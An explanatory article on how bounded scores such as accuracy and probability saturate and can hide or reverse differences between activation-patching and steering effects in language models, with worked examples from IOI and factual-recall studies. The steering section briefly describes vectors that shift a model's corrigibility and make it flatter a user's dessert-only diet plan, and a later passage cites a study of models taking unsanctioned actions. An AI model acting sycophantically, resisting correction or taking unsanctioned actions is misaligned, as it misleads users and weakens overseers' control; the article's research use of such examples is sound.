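# Metric saturation in interpretability: how ceilings and floors hide differences between patching and steering effects

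## What do patching and steering measure?

Activation patching and steering are common experiments in interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Both measure how much a language model's output changes when a researcher alters its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. In patching, the researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations. Many of the scores used to measure the change have a highest possible value, the ceiling, and a lowest, the floor. Metric saturation occurs when such a score barely moves even though the underlying quantity keeps changing. The distance between the baseline score and the limit is called headroom. If a model already answers 99% of prompts correctly, an intervention meant to improve it has one percentage point of headroom.

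### From the residual stream to a probability

The language models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, the embedding. Each layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Writing $h$ for the residual stream at one position, a layer performs

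$$h \leftarrow h + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

Each attention layer consists of heads that run in parallel and add their own outputs to the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can sensibly ask what a single head contributed.

After the last layer the model rescales the stream (a step called layer norm) and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. Out comes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. Softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

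$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens reads "The Colosseum is in" and gives "Rome" a logit of 5, "the" a logit of 4 and "Paris" a logit of 2. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. If only "Rome" and "Paris" were allowed, "Rome" would get 0.953, and its log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, would be exactly 3, the difference between the two logits. The log-odds equal the logit difference whenever only two answers are allowed.

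### Activation patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the standard walkthrough, covers factual recall, specifically which parts of the model produce "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in".

1. Save. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and store the activations of the component under study, for instance the output of one MLP.
2. Overwrite. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", and when the computation reaches that component, replace its output with the stored one. All later layers then compute from the altered value.
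3. Compare. Look at the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" and set them beside those of an unpatched run.

Repeating this for every MLP or every attention head shows which components matter for the answer. The results depend on the choice of prompts. Both prompts here are English sentences to be completed with a location, so a component that only detects English has nearly the same activation in both runs, and swapping it changes little. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would trace the language of the prompt instead of the landmark.

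A clean prompt elicits the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt is a matched prompt that does not. If the Colosseum prompt is the clean one, the three steps above are an example of noising, in which the researcher patches corrupted activations into a clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks. In denoising, the researcher patches clean activations into a corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns. Noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, and neither result implies the other.

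The corrupted prompt need not be a real sentence. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject, such as "The Space Needle". They then restored internal states to their clean values and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned, a method they called causal tracing. Other papers use "interchange intervention" or "resample ablation" for patching or for particular versions of it.

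This work often uses a task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model must continue a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and traced GPT-2 small's answer to a circuit (a subset of the model's components) of 26 attention heads. In the circuit's last step, heads called "name movers" copy the right name to the output. To corrupt an IOI prompt, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which keeps the sentence ordinary but changes the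 right answer to "John".

### Steering

Patching replaces an activation with one the model computed on another prompt. Steering leaves the activation in place and pushes it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength, a multiplier that the researcher sets. Researchers usually compute $v$ as the difference between the model's mean activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

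Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built the two sets from multiple-choice questions. One question, on corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction from one's developers), asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. The researchers appended the letter of the consenting answer to make the positive prompt and the letter of the refusing answer to make the negative one, then read off the residual stream at the position of the letter. For a set $D$ of such questions, with $a_L(x, y)$ the activation at layer $L$ on question $x$ with answer $y$,

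$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)\in D}\left[a_L(x,y_+) - a_L(x,y_-)\right].$$

The steering vector $v$ is the difference between a model's activations on the same question with opposite answers, so most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels. "Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" adds $\alpha v$ at every position after the prompt during generation. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer on 50 held-out questions was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.45 at $\alpha = -1$. This kind of vector also changes free text. With the sycophancy vector added at $\alpha = 2$, the 7-billion-parameter model praises a user's plan to eat only dessert, and at $\alpha = -2$ it advises against the plan.

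*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that adding a steering vector with a fixed $\alpha$ does not adjust for how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context, so the same $\alpha$ can produce different amounts of the behaviour on different prompts.

### The scores

Patching and steering both need a metric for how far the output changed, and the literature contains at least eight. The three-token vocabulary is enough to illustrate most of them. Suppose the clean run on the Colosseum prompt has the logits given earlier (Rome 5, "the" 4, Paris 2), the corrupted run on the Louvre prompt has the Rome and Paris logits swapped (Rome 2, "the" 4, Paris 5), and a denoising patch changes the corrupted run's logits to Rome 4.5, "the" 4, Paris 3.

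| Score | Range | Clean run | Corrupted run | Patched run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (is "Rome" on top?) | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of "Rome" | 0 to 1 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Log-probability of "Rome" | −∞ to 0 | −0.35 | −3.35 | −0.60 |
| Logit difference, Rome minus Paris | unbounded | 3 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Normalised patching effect | usually 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 to ∞ | 0 | 2.01 | 0.07 |

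**Accuracy** is the share of prompts that the model answers correctly, from 0 to 1, but studies define a correct answer differently. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names in each IOI sentence and found that GPT-2 small ranked the correct one higher 99.3% of the time. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, the correct name had to beat every other token in the vocabulary, and the same model scored 92%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for the same model. An IOI accuracy means little without its scoring rule, though the prompts also differ between these studies, so it is hard to tell how much of each gap comes from the scoring.

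**Interchange accuracy** is the share of prompts on which a patch changes the model's top answer to the predicted one, again from 0 to 1. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the researcher runs the model on "17+25=" and replaces only the features thought to hold the carried 1 with their values from "30+47=", where there is nothing to carry. If those features do hold the carried 1, the model outputs 32 instead of 42. The model's own mistakes also lower the score. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) found lower interchange accuracy on inputs that the model gets wrong, and Mueller and colleagues drop such inputs before scoring.

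**Probability** is the softmax output for the correct answer, from 0 to 1. The patching effect is the patched run's probability minus the corrupted run's. These effects can be small in absolute terms. Meng and colleagues found that, across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, corruption lowered the probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of them. Some researchers first rescale the probabilities of two candidate answers to sum to 1, which removes the influence of all other tokens.

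**Log-probability** is the natural logarithm of that probability. It runs from minus infinity up to 0, so it has a ceiling and no floor.

**Logit difference** ($d$) is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. It can take any value and is positive when the correct answer has the higher logit. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) also use it for steering, where it is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that does not.

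**The normalised patching effect** places the patched run on a scale between the other two:

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

The normalized logit difference is 0 when the patch does nothing and 1 when it fully restores the clean logit difference. Zhang and Nanda note that it typically lies between those values, but it can fall outside them. Mueller and colleagues score circuits with a ratio of the same form, where 1 means that the circuit matches the whole model. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) reported averages of that ratio over circuit sizes, and one method reached 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2 2B. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

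**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence**, $\sum_i p_i^{\text{clean}} \log (p_i^{\text{clean}}/p_i)$, compares the model's entire output distribution with that of the clean run. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

**A judge score** is a rating that a second language model gives to generated text, on whatever bounded scale its instructions lay down. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the target behaviour they showed. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, has a judge give separate ratings for the presence of the target concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. Fluency is there because a steered model can otherwise score well by emitting fragments related to the concept and the instruction that no person could follow. Each rating is 0, 1 or 2. In the instructions that *Contrastive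 Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reproduces for the concept rating, 0 means absent, 1 means present "but minimally or awkwardly incorporated", and 2 means more fully and naturally integrated. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which *Steering LLMs?* (2026) writes as

$$\frac{3}{\text{instruction}^{-1} + \text{concept}^{-1} + \text{fluency}^{-1}}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. Such judges agree with people only moderately, about as well as people agree with one another. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites AxBench's own check, in which five participants each scored 30 steered texts. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the human raters and 0.57 among the human raters.

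### Two interventions at 99%

Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small's performance in three ways on the same set of IOI prompts. The model ranked the correct name above the other name in 99.3% of cases, gave the correct name a mean probability of 49%, and had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the two names. The ranking accuracy is almost at its ceiling, the mean probability is about halfway up its scale, and the logit difference has no ceiling.

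In a hypothetical test of two patches on 100 IOI prompts, each patch copies one component's activation from a version of the prompt with the names' roles swapped, where the model predicts "John" instead of "Mary". Each patch makes "John" the top answer on 99 of the 100 prompts, so both have an interchange accuracy of 99%. On a typical prompt, "Mary" leads "John" by 3 logits before patching. "John" leads by 1 after the first patch and by 10 after the second. The first patch therefore moves the logit difference by 4 and the second by 13, more than three times as far. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would miss this difference and could easily report that the two components matter equally.

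## Why do accuracy and probability stop registering change?

Probability would have separated the two patches that both had 99% interchange accuracy. If "John" and "Mary" are the only options, a lead of 1 logit gives "John" a probability of 0.73, and a lead of 10 gives it 0.99995. But a lead of 5 already gives 0.993, so probability would hardly separate it from a lead of 10. Accuracy and probability both depend on the logit difference $d$, and each barely changes over some ranges of $d$.

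### Probability and log-probability

When a model can only choose between a correct answer and one wrong answer, softmax reduces to a function of $d$ alone:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{correct}}}}{e^{z_{\text{correct}}} + e^{z_{\text{wrong}}}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

This is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Its slope is

$$\frac{dp}{dd} = \frac{e^{-d}}{(1+e^{-d})^2} = p(1-p).$$

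The slope of the probability with respect to the logit difference $d$ peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.99$ or $p = 0.01$ it is 0.0099, so a small change in $d$ moves the probability about 25 times less than at $p = 0.5$. Near the ceiling, the headroom $1-p$ is roughly $e^{-d}$, so each additional logit removes about 63% of the remaining headroom. The probability keeps rising with $d$, but the increases soon become too small to notice.

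Log-probability saturates only at the ceiling. Since $\log p = -\log(1+e^{-d})$, its slope with respect to the logit difference $d$ is $1-p$. This slope is almost 1 near the floor, so log-probability changes by nearly as much as $d$ there, but it approaches 0 near the ceiling, as does the slope of the probability. The table shows seven steps of +2 in $d$ for a single prompt.

| Step in $d$ | $p$ | Gain in $p$ | Gain in $\log p$ | Top answer |
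|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.002 to 0.018 | 0.016 | 1.98 | wrong |
| −4 to −2 | 0.018 to 0.119 | 0.10 | 1.89 | wrong |
| −2 to 0 | 0.119 to 0.500 | 0.38 | 1.43 | wrong, then tied |
| 0 to 2 | 0.500 to 0.881 | 0.38 | 0.57 | tied, then correct |
| 2 to 4 | 0.881 to 0.982 | 0.10 | 0.11 | correct |
| 4 to 6 | 0.982 to 0.998 | 0.016 | 0.016 | correct |
| 6 to 8 | 0.998 to 0.9997 | 0.002 | 0.002 | correct |

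The largest gain in probability is nearly 180 times the smallest, although every step is the same size in logits. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. They prefer logits as the unit because components add their outputs to the residual stream. Suppose a component always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. On an IOI prompt, it adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components do, but its effect on the probability depends on all of them.

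Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) give a more extreme case in *Forbidden Facts*. Raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in its logit, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by only 0.01. When the probability falls from 1% to 0.0001%, it again changes by less than a percentage point, but the log-probability falls by 9.21. Log-probability is therefore a reasonable score for a noising patch that destroys a behaviour, but a poor one for an intervention that strengthens an answer the model already favours.

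Equal steps in $d$ are easier to recognise in odds, because adding a constant to $d$ multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by a constant factor. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which models how often language models take unsanctioned actions under different conditions, points out that the changes from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds. Each is a step of about 0.7 logits, but in percentage points they are 1, 5, 17 and 2.

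The same curve applies when a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that adding $c$ to one token's logit, with all others held fixed, adds exactly $c$ to its log-odds against the rest of the vocabulary, so the slope is again $p(1-p)$. However, a prompt's position on the curve depends on which tokens are included. At GPT-2 small's mean logit difference on IOI, 3.56, the correct name would have a probability of 0.97 in a two-way choice, close to the ceiling. The correct name's mean probability over the full vocabulary is 49%, near the steepest point of the curve. Rescaling the two names' probabilities to sum to 1 therefore removes most of the headroom.

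The same argument applies to steering. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) both use simplified models in which log-odds change linearly with the steering strength $\alpha$. In these models, probability follows a sigmoid as $\alpha$ grows, even if the steered logits do not level off.

### Accuracy

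On a single prompt, accuracy is 0 when the logit difference $d$ is negative and 1 when it is positive, so it changes only when $d$ crosses zero. Accuracy over a dataset looks smooth only because prompts have different values of $d$ and cross zero at different points. If an intervention adds $\delta$ to $d$ on every prompt, accuracy rises only by the share of prompts on which $d$ was between $-\delta$ and 0.

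If GPT-2 small's logit differences on IOI are normally distributed, their mean and the model's ranking accuracy imply a standard deviation of about 1.45. Adding 2 to every prompt's logit difference would then raise accuracy from 99.3% to 99.99%, while subtracting 2 would lower it to about 86%. The drop in accuracy is almost 20 times as large as the gain, although both interventions shift the logit difference by the same amount.

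*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) gives an exact bound that needs no such assumption. If an intervention moves no logit by more than $\varepsilon$, it can change the top answer only on prompts where the leading token was ahead by $2\varepsilon$ or less. In the worst case, the leading token's logit falls by $\varepsilon$ and its nearest rival's rises by $\varepsilon$. If "Mary" leads by 3 logits on a prompt, a patch that moves every logit by less than 1.5 cannot change the top answer, so accuracy on that prompt stays the same.

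A patch can have a substantial effect without flipping the model's answer. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) patched GPT-2 small on IOI prompts to make it prefer the subject's name. They reported both the share of answers that flipped and the average percentage by which the logit difference fell. A fall of 100% means the two names have equal logits.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
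|---|---|---|
| One direction in the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in that residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The average logit difference started at about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% leaves about 1.9, and the correct name still ranks highest on nearly every prompt. The first 47 percentage points of the fall flipped 4% of the answers, and the next 77 flipped another 51%. Makelov and colleagues argue that the MLP direction works through a normally dormant pathway, so it doesn't show how the model usually solves the task. Their argument for using the logit difference does not depend on that claim. Several components often contribute to one answer, and a component that moves the log-odds halfway matters even if it takes three of them to flip the prediction.

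Heimersheim and Nanda plotted several scores for one patching experiment on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" in GPT-2 medium. The score based on the correct token's rank jumps around layer 15, where "Paris" overtakes the last tokens ranked above it, and shows none of the other changes. The probability jumps around layer 17, although the logit difference rises only modestly there, and flattens after layer 18. The log-probability barely rises after layer 17. Someone looking for the layer where the model "retrieves" Paris could easily pick a different layer from each curve.

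### When can two interventions change places?

Compression shrinks differences, but it cannot reverse them on one prompt with one baseline. The sigmoid always rises with $d$, so if intervention A produces a higher logit difference than B, it also produces a higher probability and log-probability. Accuracy may score the two as equal but cannot rank B above A. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* describes a case of this with image crops.

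That 2020 paper switched from probabilities to log-odds when choosing the best crop of an image, because several crops had probabilities close to 100%. The switch spreads the crops' scores out without changing their order.

The order of two interventions can reverse when a researcher averages over prompts. Suppose one prompt has a baseline of $d = 0$ and another has a baseline of $d = 4$. Intervention A adds 2 to $d$ on both prompts, while intervention B adds 1 on the first and 5 on the second.

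| | Gain in $p$ from $d = 0$ | Gain in $p$ from $d = 4$ | Mean gain in $p$ | Mean gain in $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.381 | 0.016 | 0.198 | 2 |
| B | 0.231 | 0.018 | 0.124 | 3 |

B has the larger mean effect on the logit difference, but A has the larger mean effect on the probability. Both metrics show a larger effect for A on the first prompt and for B on the second. The means disagree because the probability on the second prompt can rise by at most 0.018. B raises the logit difference there by 3 logits more than A does, but this adds only 0.002 to the probability, so the first prompt determines which mean is larger. A also has the larger mean effect on log-probability, 0.29 compared with 0.20 for B.

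Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual recall and found that the choice of metric could reverse which token position had the larger effect. They compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompts by adding noise to the embeddings, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle tokens by probability, but 0.77 times by logit difference. When they replaced tokens instead, the last token had the larger effect by both metrics, at 4.33 times by probability and 1.22 times by logit difference. Compression may be only part of the explanation, because probability over the full vocabulary also depends on the logits of tokens other than the two answers.

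Different baselines can reverse the ranking of two effects even without averaging. If A adds 1 logit on a prompt that starts at $d = 0$, the probability rises by 0.23. If B adds 3 logits on a prompt that starts at $d = 4$, it rises by only 0.017. Statisticians know this problem from clinical trials. *Robust Estimation of Moderated Causal Excursion Odds Ratio in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2025) gives an example in which a treatment raises the rate of an outcome from 40% to 60% in one group and from 80% to 90% in another. The first group's gain is twice as large in percentage points, but the odds rise by a factor of 2.25 in both groups. If the second group had reached 92%, its gain would have been larger than the first group's in odds but still smaller in percentage points.

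Steering studies often compare changes in probability from different starting points. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores each vector by the change in the target token's probability and compares 24 families of concepts. This score depends on both the vector's strength and the token's starting probability. Raising a token's logit by three increases its probability from 0.1% to 2%, or from 10% to 69%.

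### Three causes of a flat score

A score can stay flat as an intervention gets stronger even when the metric isn't saturated. The metric may be compressing a change that is still happening, but it is also possible that the model's computation has levelled off or that the experiment has too few samples to show a difference. Measuring the logit difference and using a larger sample usually distinguishes these cases.

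| Cause | Logit difference | Effect of more prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The metric compresses | keeps moving | the score still moves very little |
| The model has levelled off | flat as well | both stay flat |
| Too few samples | uncertain, or moving | a difference in the score emerges |

Accuracy can level off near its ceiling while a model is still learning. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested checkpoints of the language model Olmo 7B on multiple-choice questions about colours, with the right colour stated in the prompt. Accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. The gap between the logits of the right letter and the others kept widening long after that, and the model put most of its probability on the right letter only after sustained training.

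A researcher who has kept only the accuracies can't recover the lost differences with any formula. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) shows this with simulated exam results. As the exam became too easy, the share of perfect scores rose from 0.2% to 24.7%, and the number of distinct ability estimates among the top fifth of examinees fell from about 369 to 43. The number of distinct estimates fell equally on a bounded and an unbounded scale, because two examinees with identical answers get identical estimates on any scale. Probability preserves the order in principle, but rounding can erase it. For example, every $d$ above 7.6 gives a probability of 1.000 to three decimal places. In both cases, the researcher has to go back to the logits to recover the differences.

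If the logits are flat too, the plateau comes from the model rather than from the choice of metric. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled an image's pixels from zero up to their real values and recorded how Inception, an image classifier, responded. The output levelled off, but so did the scores before softmax and the activations in intermediate layers, so softmax alone could not explain the plateau. Language models can show plateaus too. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved the residual stream gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on another, and found regions where the output hardly changed, separated by boundaries where it changed sharply. The boundaries grew sharper with training and with model size. A steering vector would have little effect while the residual stream stayed inside such a region, however sensitive the metric.

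Researchers have had a similar debate about "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a metric can create the jump. If an underlying score rises smoothly with scale but a benchmark counts only whether it passes a threshold, the benchmark records no success until the score crosses that threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this explanation on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, by replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct choice and with the Brier score, a squared error of the probabilities. Improvement still began only when the training loss fell below a certain point. Compression of the probability is an unlikely reason for the earlier flat stretch, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options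 gives each one 25%, where the sigmoid has three-quarters of its maximum slope. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

Too few samples can look much like saturation, and the two can occur together. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, studied single columns of MLP weights in medical language models. They evened out the sizes of the weights in a column, kept their signs, and measured the change in the correct answer's logit lead over its strongest rival. In MedGemma, evening out columns that support its answers on one exam raised the lead on another, PubMedQA, by an average of 0.018 logits. They measured the lead only on questions the model already answered correctly, where a larger lead cannot improve accuracy.

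Shreyas and colleagues then replaced the activations of all these neurons with their average values and scored the full set of PubMedQA questions. Accuracy changed by −0.4 percentage points, which is within the evaluation set's resolution of 1 point, so a small loss cannot be distinguished from no change. The second intervention also differed from the first, and it removed both columns that help on PubMedQA and columns that hurt, so their effects may have cancelled. Determining which explanation is right would require measuring the logit lead and accuracy under the same intervention and on the same questions, with enough questions to detect a change of less than a point.

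## Which patching findings depend on the metric?

The direct test is to score the same set of patches with several metrics. Zhang and Nanda did this in 2023, in what they believed was the first systematic study of how choices such as the metric affect activation patching. They used denoising throughout, so every effect is a change from the corrupted run. On IOI, they patched one attention head of GPT-2 small at a time and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. For factual recall, they patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of".

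They also tested two types of corruption. In token replacement, they swapped the key words for similar ones, as in the two landmark prompts. In the noise version, they followed Meng and colleagues and added random noise to the embeddings of those words, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The type of corruption affects how the metrics compare because it sets the baseline and therefore the headroom.

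### Heads that lower the right answer

Two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and 11.10 (layer 11, head 10), push the model away from the correct name on IOI prompts. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected the same five helpful heads with probability, logit difference and KL divergence. They also detected both negative heads with logit difference and KL divergence, but only 10.7 with probability.

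Head 11.10 went undetected because a probability cannot fall below zero. In the corrupted run, the original correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could have an average effect below −0.03. The mean effect over all heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so the detection threshold, two standard deviations below the mean, was −0.027. A negative head was therefore detected only if it removed at least 90% of the remaining probability. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so it removed about 73%. A positive head could raise the probability by up to 0.97, more than 30 times as much as a negative head could lower it.

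The same effect looks larger in log-odds. On a single prompt, a fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.008 lowers the log-odds by 1.3. With noise on the second "John", the baseline probability was 0.13 instead of 0.03. The same fall in log-odds from that baseline would lower the probability by 0.09, to about 0.04. Zhang and Nanda detected both negative heads with the probability metric when they used noise.

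They then replaced all three names with unrelated ones, so that "John and Mary [...] John" became, for example, "Alice and Bob [...] Carol". The average probability of the original correct name was now 0.0005, which left it almost no room to fall. They detected neither negative head using probability, but could still detect them using logit difference.

In another variant, they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" and left the second "John" unchanged. The table gives how many of the three name movers they detected, then how many of the two negative name movers.

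| Corruption | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" replaced with "Mary" | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Noise on second "John" | 1 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| First "John" and "Mary" replaced with random names | 3 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Noise on first "John" and "Mary" | 3 and 2 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |

Only the logit difference revealed both negative heads every time. But even with that metric, the number of name movers found rose from one to three when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names instead of the third. For the name movers, the choice of words to corrupt mattered at least as much as the metric.

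A floor can't explain every miss in the table. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a harmful patch can always increase it, yet it missed the negative heads in the last two rows. The detection rule may be one reason. A few heads with very large effects increase the standard deviation, which moves the detection threshold further out for every other head.

With noise on the second "John", head 0.10 appeared to harm performance by both probability and KL divergence, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Its effect was also negative by logit difference, but too small to count. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupted this head, which is in the first layer and reads the noisy embeddings directly. If so, the corruption caused the negative effect, and the metrics differed only in how strongly they showed it.

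Two other tasks showed a similar pattern with token replacement. In one, a four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function with the name of an argument. Zhang and Nanda detected seven combinations of head and token position by logit difference, three by KL divergence and two by probability. The two heads they found by probability typically had the largest effects, and earlier work had identified them as the heads that move the answer to the output. In the other task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17" with a later year. Zhang and Nanda detected five helpful heads by logit difference and three by probability. Earlier studies using more elaborate methods had found four of the five, including one of the two that Zhang and Nanda missed by probability.

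A longer list of detected combinations isn't always better. When Zhang and Nanda used noise on the Python task, they detected 14 combinations by logit difference, but they describe the results as quite noisy. The logit difference registers small effects whether or not they are related to the task.

Dividing by a baseline near the floor causes the opposite problem. Stolfo and colleagues had scored patches on arithmetic problems partly by the relative change in the right answer's probability:

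$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A rise from 0.001 to 0.011 scores 10 on this measure, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.11 scores 0.1, although both are gains of one percentage point. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and got an extremely sharp peak at certain layers. They traced the peak to the measure's denominator, the baseline, which was usually tiny under token replacement and so magnified the differences between layers. With noise, the baseline was usually larger and magnified the differences much less.

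### Where does GPT-2 XL recall a fact?

Meng and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. In Zhang and Nanda's comparison of token positions, described earlier, the ratio of the last token's effect to the middle tokens' effect was higher by probability than by logit difference under both corruptions. With noise, the ratio by logit difference was only 0.77, meaning the last token had a smaller effect than the middle tokens.

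The shape of the sigmoid could produce such a gap. On the 145 pairs, GPT-2 XL had an average logit difference of 6.85 in favour of the right answer. Each prompt was used once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one, so under token replacement the corrupted runs started at an average of −6.85. The sigmoid is almost flat there and becomes steeper as $d$ rises towards 0. In a two-way choice, a patch that adds 2 logits from that baseline raises the probability by 0.007, while one that adds 4 raises it by 0.054, about eight times as much.

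Probability can therefore turn a modest lead for one token into a prominent peak. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that patching plots in general become "overly sharp" when the metric is probability.

The two metrics measure different things, so this does not make the logit difference the correct measure of where recall happens. Probability better reflects which activations are enough to make the model output "Paris", while the logit difference better reflects how much each activation contributes to the gap between the logits for "Paris" and "Kyoto", including contributions too small to change the output. If many weak effects at the middle tokens add up to as much as a few strong ones at the last token, the two positions will look equally important under the logit difference.

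The ratio of 0.77 is the hardest to interpret. Replacing the landmark points the model to a specific wrong answer, but adding noise does not, so Zhang and Nanda took the wrong answer from the paired prompt. There is no reason to expect noise on "The Eiffel Tower" to favour "Kyoto". Suppose that restoring the last token recovers only the information that the subject is a famous landmark, which raises the logits of "Paris" and "Kyoto" equally. The probability of "Paris" would rise while the logit difference stayed the same, so the two metrics would disagree even without saturation.

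The evidence supports only a weaker claim about the last token. With token replacement, the last token leads on both metrics, but only slightly on logit difference. With noise, which Meng and colleagues used, it leads only on probability. Zhang and Nanda also found that the last token stood out more on probability than on logit difference when they patched other numbers of layers at once, and again in GPT-J.

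The claim about the middle layers depends more on the corruption method than on the metric. Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the input with noise. When they replaced tokens instead, the peak was much weaker, whether they scored it by probability or by logit difference. Across several versions of the experiment, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. In their main runs they patched five adjacent layers together, which can also exaggerate a peak.

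### When do different scores agree?

In Heimersheim and Nanda's Eiffel Tower experiment, the rank-based score flattened around layer 15, the log-probability around layer 17 and the probability around layer 18. In their view, log-probability stops rising meaningfully once the right answer becomes the model's top guess. This is a useful rule of thumb, but a token can be the top guess with a probability of only 0.3, where the slope of its log-probability with respect to its logit is still 0.7. Their plot is consistent with this, since "Paris" becomes the top guess about two layers before the log-probability flattens.

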